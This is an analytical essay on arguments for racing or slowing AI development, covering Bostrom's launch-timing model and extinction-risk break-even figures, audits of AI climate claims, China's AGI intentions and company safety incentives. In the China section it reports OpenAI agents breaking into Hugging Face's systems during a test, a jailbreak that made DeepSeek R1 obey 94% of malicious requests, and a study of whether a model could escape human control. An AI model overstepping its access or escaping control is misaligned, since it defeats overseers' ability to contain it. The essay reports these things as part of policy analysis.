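While a careful developer takes its time, people die of diseases that AI might have cured. The benefits-first argument is based on these deaths, which most models of the AI race leave out. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to weigh them against the danger that the delay is supposed to reduce.

### The case for hurrying

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder" (Jones, 2023, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*). His examples were car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him describing medicine as being "in the stone age" compared with what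 people and machines could achieve together.

A regulator that holds back a drug for testing is not committing "murder", but a government that delayed a working vaccine for a year without good reason would be responsible for many deaths, even if nobody could name the victims. Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine, and what he thought about the lives that AI might end. He had listed trust and safety work among the enemies of progress, so he was not offering to weigh those lives against the lives AI might save.

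Dario Amodei takes the dangers of AI seriously but expects enormous benefits. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his 2024 prediction that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. According to AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects quotations, he has also suggested that human life expectancy could double to 150 and described economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world as "a dream scenario". But he is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into one year, in a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes and agrees with.

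In the 2024 essay, Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026, he gave the same range for curing most major diseases but counted it from the present. Either he thinks powerful AI has nearly arrived or his forecast has become bolder.

His forecast implies that research would move about ten times as fast. A cure that is 50 years away at the ordinary speed would arrive five years after powerful AI. If powerful AI came a year later, ordinary research would complete one of those 50 years of work in the meantime, so the cure would arrive about 11 months late. A year's delay in AI would therefore cause nearly a year's worth of additional deaths from that disease, though most of those people would die several years after the delay.

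The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of the argument that going slower would cost lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to its dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on building it, say that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does.

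### A year's delay in numbers

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cost all 60 million of those lives. Human extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of extinction by

60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points

AI could not prevent every death, at least not soon. If it could prevent a fifth of them, a year's delay would lead to 12 million more deaths, and it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.15 percentage points to save as many lives. Someone who puts that risk at 10% should accept the delay if it removes a seventieth of the risk, but someone who puts it at 0.1% should refuse, because even removing all of it would save fewer than 12 million lives.

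This calculation treats the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as equal losses. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but many of those who die each year are old. If the cures gave each of them ten more years, the break-even point would be much lower.

| Cost of a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| Every death, counted in lives | 0.73 percentage points |
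| A fifth of deaths, counted in lives | 0.15 |
| Every death, at ten years of life each | 0.18 |
| A fifth of deaths, at ten years of life each | 0.04 |

If AI could reverse ageing, though, everyone it saved might gain centuries, and the first row would be about right again.

The table also includes only people who are alive now. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so someone who cares about them would accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Bostrom made this point himself in 2003. The calculation also leaves out disasters short of extinction, such as an AI-designed pathogen that kills a million people, and poverty that faster growth would have ended. Including the disasters would strengthen the case for delay, while including the poverty would strengthen the case for speed.

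The most doubtful assumption is that delay reduces the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail to do so. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. A year's delay could lead to up to 60 million deaths without improving safety.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models "could greatly reduce the risk". To save as many lives as it would lose, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points if AI could prevent every death in that time, or by about 0.3 points if it could prevent a fifth of them.

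Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it, including how they train and test their models and whether they are willing to hold one back. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He is surely right, but this means the value of a delay depends on what developers do with the extra time.

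### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will soon die anyway. Around the world, 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and first asks whether they would live longer if someone launched superintelligence immediately or nobody ever did.

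Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If successful AI raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%. Both limits are high because they compare building superintelligence with never building it. They count against a permanent ban, but most people who want to slow AI down want a later launch, so the more useful question is how long to wait.

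In his simplest model of waiting, a launch today would carry a risk p of killing everyone, and safety research shrinks that risk at a steady rate r. People die at a yearly rate m before the launch and at a much lower rate, m′, after a successful one. The waiting time that gives people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − m′)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table uses his formula and his death rates of 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it.

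| Risk of a launch today | If the risk falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year | If it falls 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch now | Wait 7 months | Wait 8 months |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 1.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If progress is fast, researchers finish most of the work early, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement in safety. In the first column, launching at the best time can still carry a 19% risk of killing everyone.

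This model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people die each year, when the real figure is about 0.73%. Over a year or two, that overstates deaths more than threefold. The difference matters less over several decades, because people now alive will grow old. With the real death rate in the formula, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting almost 12 years instead of 8 months. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as people aged. A 5% risk that falls by 10% a year would still be worth taking at once.

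Bostrom tries many refinements. Caring less about the distant future generally favors waiting longer, while expecting a better quality of life after the launch favors waiting less. In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. Bostrom concludes that they should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build superintelligence and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it.

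Racing makes that pause much harder. Like Amodei, Bostrom wants the leading developer to use its lead for precautions, but he notes that any lead is now only a few months. If developers race to the point where the pause should begin, they may all reach it together, and none of them could then wait without falling behind.

An older model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), gave broadly similar results. It found that accepting an extinction risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A founder who hopes to live for centuries may therefore want to launch AGI earlier than someone who also cares about future generations.

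Readers have tended to reduce Bostrom's paper to simple advice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* (2026) with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it", though he added in the line below that a pause might make sense at the very end. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly favouring a rush and called such a position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

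Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he would not argue that it is correct to consider only people who are alive now. His conclusions depend on that restriction, which excludes the strongest reason for caution, the interests of future generations.

Another problem with the surgical comparison is that a heart patient decides only for himself. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. An early launch would impose a risk of death on children who could safely have waited, while many elderly people would die before a late one. Neither the companies that hurry on behalf of patients nor the campaigners for a slowdown have asked those patients what they want.

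### What has arrived so far

The best-known scientific success of AI is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. AlphaFold saves biologists a lot of work, but knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards developing a drug.

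Some drugs that AI helped to find have reached trials in patients. In 2025, Insilico Medicine published promising results for one of them, rentosertib, from a 12-week trial in 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs. The results are good evidence that AI can help to find a plausible drug, but doctors need larger and longer trials to learn whether rentosertib keeps people alive.

Progress has been faster in mathematics, where by February 2026 Clark was reporting on AI systems that could solve frontier proofs. Although this shows that AI can reason well, it doesn't mean cures will arrive as quickly, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for a patient's disease to progress.

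None of these advances has yet produced a visible fall in the world's death rate. Amodei's forecast could still be right, because it concerns more powerful systems than AlphaFold and the benefits would lag behind the discoveries. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach people around the world.

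Whether slow trials weaken the case for hurrying depends on how they cause the delay. If every drug needs eight years of testing, a drug discovered a year later still reaches patients a year later. But if hospitals can test only a limited number of drugs at once and promising candidates are already waiting, discovering more of them sooner mainly lengthens the queue. More trial capacity would then save more lives than a better model. A defender of speed can reply that AI may pick better candidates, and that a highly effective drug needs a smaller trial than one that barely works.

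For some diseases, the obstacle is delivering existing treatments rather than discovering new ones. More than a million people die of tuberculosis each year, although doctors have been able to cure most cases for decades. AI might help clinics find patients and deliver drugs, but much of that work depends more on money, staff and working health systems than on a frontier model.

### Checking the climate claims

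Technology companies also promise that AI will help to stop climate change. For *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) collected 154 claims in September and October 2025 that some use of AI would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The claims came from eight documents: two chapters of an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, an article that the economist Nicholas Stern co-wrote, four publications by Microsoft or its staff, and Google's 2025 environmental report. For each claim, he recorded the type of AI and the strongest evidence that the document cited.

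| Strongest evidence cited | Share of claims |
| --- | --- |
| Published academic paper | 26% |
| Company website or report | 29% |
| Media, NGOs, institutions or unpublished academic papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

He classed 150 of the claims as being about "traditional" AI, such as software that forecasts wind or recognises objects in satellite images. Only four were about general chatbots and similar consumer products, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. One was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster. He found no example of a consumer product such as ChatGPT producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

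Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030 had a particularly weak basis. A cut of that size would be roughly as much as the European Union emits, and Google was still using the figure in policy advice to the EU in April 2025. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated it from experience with its clients.

Google also said that its tool for mapping sunlight on rooftops would "help enable partners" to avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times the emissions from running the tool. But that figure includes all the emissions avoided by the solar panels, even panels that people would have installed without the tool. Google explained this in its footnotes, so the claim was not false, but few readers would have understood it correctly.

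Joshi's audit has weaknesses too. The only companies it covered were Microsoft and Google, so it provides little evidence about Amazon, Meta or OpenAI. His "traditional" category includes chatbots trained for one narrow purpose and 17 claims too vague to classify precisely, although he says none of the 17 concerned consumer products. He recorded what each claim cited but did not test whether it was true. He also left out the mathematical models behind the IEA's and Stern's estimates. His conclusion that a net benefit "lacks any credible basis" therefore goes further than his evidence.

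Publicity made the result sound even stronger. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels announced in *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) that 74% of the industry's claims were "unproven", apparently by counting every claim that did not cite a published paper. Global Warming Is Real then called 74% of the claims a "hoax" in *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI’s Climate Benefits* (2026). According to a press report reprinted in e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*, Google replied to the criticism, Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond.

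AI could cut global emissions by much less than 5 to 10% and still be worthwhile for the climate. Joshi cites an estimate that AI emitted between 33 and 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, at most about 0.2% of the world's total. A 1% cut in global emissions would easily offset that, at least until AI's own emissions grew several times over. The companies would still have to show that the cut was real and that it required the large models that account for most of the growth in energy use.

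### Narrow tools and general models

David Rolnick, a researcher who has worked on machine learning and climate change since 2019, says that the AI that helps the climate is mostly different from the AI that uses a lot of energy. Joshi quotes him as writing, "We can have the former without the latter." The company Schneider Electric forecasts that generative AI will use 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030.

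The same distinction between narrow tools and general models matters for medicine. AlphaFold predicts the structures of molecules and cannot plan a cyberattack. Better driving systems could help prevent the car crashes Andreessen cites, and they don't need any knowledge of virology. A government could slow frontier general models and leave tools like these alone, so Fortune was right to ask who wanted to slow medical AI.

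The benefits-first argument for general models therefore depends on what they would add to narrow ones. Suppose AI could prevent a fifth of all deaths, but narrow tools could prevent half of those without general models. Delaying general models by a year would result in 6 million additional deaths instead of 12 million. The delay would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points.

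Bostrom accepts that narrow AI could change his conclusions. If people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, without AGI, they could wait 50 years for a safer AGI with about the same risk of dying before it arrived as they now face in less than ten years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

But narrow tools may not be enough. Amodei's 2024 forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* is about powerful AI speeding up research as a whole, and a system that can only predict protein shapes can't decide what to study next. General models can also write the software for narrow tools and interpret their results, so slowing them would probably slow some medical research too, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

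### Who pays before the benefit arrives

When a company claims a distant benefit for "AI" in general, it can hide the harm that one particular product does now. Karen Hao, a journalist whom Joshi quotes, compares this to using the merits of bicycles to justify building rockets, on the grounds that both are transport. People who live beside a gas-fired data centre breathe its exhaust now, whether the centre is used to predict protein structures or to make videos.

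Fatalism about climate targets can also hide the harm from extra emissions. Missing a target by a lot does more damage than missing it by a little. Joshi lists Eric Schmidt among the prominent technology figures who have declared climate goals essentially unachievable. People who believe the world will miss its targets anyway may see extra emissions as harmless and consider only the hope that AI will solve the problem.

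Accepting a loss now for a benefit later is often sensible. Germany's solar subsidies in the 2000s looked like poor value until panels became cheap, and critics could argue about them because households saw the charge on their electricity bills. Bostrom is similarly open about the risk of hurrying, since his formula includes the probability of killing everyone. Technology companies have been less open about energy. Google has published the emissions of a single chatbot query, but according to Joshi, Google, Microsoft and Meta don't disclose how much of their growing electricity use comes from AI.

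## Is the rival really running the same race?

The benefits-first argument works without a rival, but the right-winner argument works only if a rival is close behind, is also trying to build AGI and would use it worse. For almost everyone who makes the right-winner argument in the United States, that rival is China. If China is far behind or wants something other than AGI, American developers have time to be careful. If China would handle AGI about as well as they would, it matters much less who builds it first.

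### What Beijing wants

The fullest official statement of China's aims is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually shortened to AI+. Its adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents are penetration rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes this as integrating AI into 90% of the economy, which is a much bigger claim. The policy covers laboratories, factories, farms, schools, clinics and local government, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

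Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI could do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) mentions AGI only briefly. In the English wording of Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". A post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* puts this at less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, points out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the government's annual work report for 2026 left AGI out. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth pursuing but not urgent. She adds that the Chinese term means something closer to "general-purpose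 AI", although Xinhua, China's state news agency, translates it as AGI.

A government with a secret AGI project might also write one cautious phrase about AGI, so how China uses its chips is better evidence. According to Transformer, the state has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

China is still plainly competing with the United States over chips, robots, weapons and exports. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the previous one. He told DigiChina that it has striking similarities to the American AI Action Plan, including military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes a pledge to use "extraordinary measures", and Janes, the defence publisher,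 reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare. But China can compete in all these areas without trying to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right about the government for now, though it could change.

### What the companies want

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Alibaba has publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence, which challenged the belief that China cares only about practical applications, according to an NBC News article summarised by CSET (2025), the Georgetown research centre. The companies also have some ties to the state. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and valued partly on the expectation of state support.

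Asia Society also found that Chinese developers define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Human work includes designing weapons and doing AI research, so a company that reached this goal might also have built the kind of AI people fear, even though the goal sounds more modest than the American version.

The difference in spending is clearer. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while American companies were putting hundreds of billions into data centres. Some prominent Chinese scientists also favour a different route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world, which would mean that larger chatbots won't be enough.

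Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that spreading AI through industry suits a country with plenty of factories and data. With fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese companies would be unwise to rely entirely on scale. She is probably right, but defenders of export controls can use the same point. If Chinese companies are holding back partly because they lack chips, selling them chips could change their plans.

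Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. *Against racing to AGI* denies that a race to AGI is under way, although it accepts that the rhetoric has moved in that direction. The idea that the Chinese state is sprinting towards AGI can fairly be called a fiction, at least on the public evidence, but the word is too strong for the AGI ambitions of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

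### How far behind is China?

Several organisations have tried to measure the American lead. Stanford University publishes an annual *AI Index*, the research group Epoch AI tracks models and computing power, and the British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. Anthropic gives its own estimates in its paper on 2028.

| What they compared | American lead | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
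| Ratings by people who compare two models' answers, March 2026 | 2.7% | Stanford |
| Scores on a combined index of many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Closed models against open ones, late 2025 | 4 to 8 months | AI Security Institute |
| "Intelligence" of the best models, May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |
| Access to computing power, if Washington tightens its controls | About 11 times as much | A study cited by Anthropic |
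| Private investment in AI, 2025 | About 23 times as much | Stanford |

China has either almost caught up or is far behind, depending on the row. The first row is the most favorable to China. Its ratings work like chess ratings. At a rating of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is around 40 points, which would mean people preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But most people ask ordinary questions that both models can answer well, so these ratings may hide a larger difference on hard scientific or programming tasks.

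Epoch measures how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese one does now. When models improve quickly, a lag of seven months can be a big difference in ability. Many of the best open models (those that anyone can download) are Chinese, but the British comparison isn't strictly between countries, and it would miss a strong Chinese model that its developer kept closed. None of these measures covers models that companies keep to themselves, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model only to selected partners.

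The measurements also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which alarmed many American policymakers. In DigiChina's *Forum* on that month's World AI Conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese models were "approaching the frontier".

The last two rows show what each country has available for building future models. They heavily favour the United States, though Stanford's figure leaves out money from the Chinese state. It seems odd that China could be only months behind with so much less computing power. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, American chips rented in South-East Asia, and distillation from American models. It cites a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers. Anthropic loses money from distillation, so it has a reason to stress it, but some of the evidence comes from prosecutors and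 the press. Efficient engineering is surely part of the explanation too.

If Anthropic is right about distillation, the danger of China finishing first is smaller than you'd guess from the short gap. A developer that learns by copying the leader can stay close without being able to overtake it, and would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. But being a few months behind might be good enough for China's purposes, and Anthropic worries that China could put slightly weaker models to use faster.

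The teacher and blogger Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the leader in AI would be ahead in. Even with a model that scores well, somebody still has to find the minerals and run the production line to build a drone. Being ahead matters for security when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by giving it a cyberweapon that the other can't detect. A lead of a few points on a leaderboard would not make that kind of difference.

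### Would China use it worse?

This premise combines a claim about politics with one about carelessness, and the political claim has better support. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control ethnic minorities. Governments have always needed people to carry out repression. Capable AI could remove that limit, which is alarming regardless of any forecast about AGI.

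It is less clear how far an American lead would help. The Chinese government can already use models well behind the frontier to repress people, and a two-year American lead would not free anyone in Xinjiang. The lead would matter more if AI can provide a decisive advantage that China could otherwise use to impose its will on other countries.

The evidence on carelessness is more mixed. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's testing centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021,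 apparently Chinese ones, in which developers published a safety report for 3.6%.

She also finds that this is changing. Tencent became the first major Chinese company to publish outside tests for the most serious risks, in an 81-page report on its Hy4 model. DeepSeek paid a third party to study whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of a newer Kimi model. It would be reasonable to wait for several years of such steps before calling them a habit.

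China's rules are in some ways stricter than America's. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Much of what these rules cover is political content, and a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square may still explain how to make a nerve agent. In July 2026, though, Xi Jinping publicly warned of "loss of control" of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, but that it wasn't clear whether China's leaders worried about alignment as safety researchers do. In September, officials added loss of control to their AI safety framework, according to Thorbecke, and they have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system.

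Open release is a weakness because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can remove its safeguards. Xi has repeated his support for open models, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks one attraction is that they make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But open release is hard to reconcile with the fear that China will use AGI to dominate everyone else, because a company that gives its model away can't keep the advantage to itself. Chinese companies could pose both risks if they gave away their weaker models and kept the best, as Alibaba now does.

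American developers publish more safety tests, and their models have refused dangerous requests far more often. This is evidence that they take greater care, but mainly over misuse by customers. In September 2026 Amodei wrote, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". That gives the US companies too much credit, because two months earlier OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of the agents. American developers also work with more capable systems, so they need to be more careful than their Chinese competitors just to be equally safe.

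### What if China changes its mind?

Someone who favours racing can accept nearly all of this and still want to race. They can argue that China's leaders could decide as soon as next month that AGI matters more than anything else, and that a country that has lost its lead may never regain it. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes an interview in which Dean Ball, who worked on the American AI Action Plan, says he is relieved that China doesn't seem "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced of AGI's importance. He adds that a country that comes to the idea late suffers more for it, and that dangerous outcomes are then very possible.

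The first half of the argument is sound. AI went from a minor item to a central one between two Chinese five-year plans, and Xi can redirect banks and companies in a way no American president can. But he can't produce advanced chips just by ordering it. If China is as short of them as Anthropic believes, a new Chinese push for AGI would take time, and large data centres are hard to hide. That should give Washington some warning, unless China steals a finished American model. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the models better, and an even faster American programme would mean that any stolen model was more capable.

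The second half depends on how quickly a lead compounds. An article for the Lowy Institute claims that the first country to build AGI would keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, with fatal results for the loser. It predicts that this belief will push both governments to launch systems they know are unsafe. Another Lowy Institute article predicts that Chinese companies will follow closely if Americans build superintelligence, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

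Nobody can rule out a permanent lead, so it's reasonable to guard against one. That would mean watching China's computing power, protecting American models from theft, and being able to speed up if China does. It doesn't require developers to drop safety tests while China is still mainly putting AI agents into phones and factories.

### The bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice before armed itself against a rival that turned out to be far behind. The first time was during the Second World War. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and scientists who had fled the Nazis warned that Hitler might get an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable and helped start the American programme that became the Manhattan Project.

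In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project the next month because his reason for joining was gone. Almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used it on Japan in August.

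The Manhattan Project shows that a project can continue after the rival that justified it is gone. By late 1944 it had factories, a huge budget, and scientists who wanted to see whether the bomb would work. AI companies have all of these too, so proof that China isn't racing might change less than critics hope. But the original fear wasn't necessarily an excuse, since nobody in 1941 could have known how the German project would go. Momentum wasn't necessarily the only reason the work continued either, because the war with Japan was not over and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

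The "missile gap" is a better example of a mistaken estimate. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American forecasters warned that it could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these warnings by boasting about Soviet production. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that the United States was ahead.

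Kennedy's government built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of the later Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

The missile gap shows that sincere analysts, interested parties and a boastful rival can together produce a mistake that lasts for years. The Soviet missiles were real and the mistake was about their number, so the case doesn't show that the threat was imaginary. Satellite photographs helped correct the count, but a similar mistake about AI may be harder to correct, because photographs of a data centre can't show what the models inside can do.

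### How a mistaken belief comes true

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a mistake about the rival's plans doesn't affect the decision, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose instead that both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. With invented numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each, racing alone is worth 8, a race between both is worth 4, and holding back while the other races is worth 0.

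Each government's best choice now depends on whether it believes the other is racing. If American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is racing, restraint is worth 8 to them (0.8 × 10) and racing 7.2 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4). If they think the chance is 40%, restraint is worth 6 and racing 6.4. Racing becomes the better choice when they put the chance above one in three. Suppose China was holding back all along, but a frightening advertisement pushed the officials' estimate above that level. They start to race, and once China sees this, its best choice is to race too. Both sides end up with 4 instead of 10, and the officials take China's racing as evidence that they were right, although China raced only in response to them.

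Underestimating a rival is also harmful in this example, since a government that holds back alone gets nothing. The example shows why accurate information is worth paying for, and why an exaggeration that seems harmless in a budget hearing may do damage. It gives no general reason to assume the best about China.

Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told DigiChina that the new Five-Year Plan is sharper and more concerned with security than the last one, which came before the main American chip controls. Chinese planners now want a whole system of chips, software and data that the United States can't cut off, though self-reliance in chips is not yet a race to AGI. China had also been spending heavily on its own chips for years before the controls, as Anthropic points out, so the controls strengthened an existing policy.

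The reaction could also be military. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting, or act against Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Anthropic instead expects a large lead to deter aggression and make Beijing readier to talk about safety. Either could happen, probably depending on whether China's leaders expect the winner to leave them alone.

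Talk of dominance gives them little reason to expect that. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 when Washington published its Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

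## Can companies race to be the safest?

Guardrails are easier to argue for when a competitor already has them, and the race to the top relies on this. The careful company is supposed to lead by example. Amodei stresses that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

### How a safeguard could spread

Amodei's main example is hiring. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates cite the practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false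 impression of how much recruits care.

A safeguard spreads across the industry this way only if one company adopts it, somebody rewards that company, competitors copy it, and lawmakers eventually require it of the rest. An example with invented numbers shows where this can break down. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 5 units a year and attracts 8 units of business from its only competitor. The company gains 3 by adopting it first, and the competitor loses 8. If the competitor copies the safeguard, it wins back the business and is down only 5, so it copies. Neither company then wants to drop the safeguard, since that would save 5 and lose 8. Both earn less than before, but the public is safer.

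If the safeguard costs 10, the first company would be 2 worse off for adopting it, because it would gain only 8 units of business. If it adopted the safeguard anyway, out of conscience, its competitor wouldn't follow, because losing 8 units of business is better than paying 10. Companies wouldn't adopt the cheaper safeguard either if only half the customers could tell who had it, because it would then attract only 4 units of business. And if nobody can check, a company can claim to have the safeguard and win the extra business without paying for it.

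Customers also pay mainly for their own protection. A bank wants an AI agent that hackers can't hijack, but it gains very little from the model's refusal to tell someone else how to make a nerve agent. Researchers choosing an employer may care more about protecting the public, which is probably why Amodei's best example is about hiring.

A law can require safeguards that cost more than they earn, because every competitor has to pay for them too. But lawmakers find it easier to require what most companies already do, so the first laws are likely to cover safeguards that were cheap enough for companies to adopt without a law.

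### The pledge of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, a company's policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. This Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that Anthropic would have to apply once a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready in time (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The policy described the safeguards for Anthropic's next models in detail but left those for much more capable ones largely undefined.

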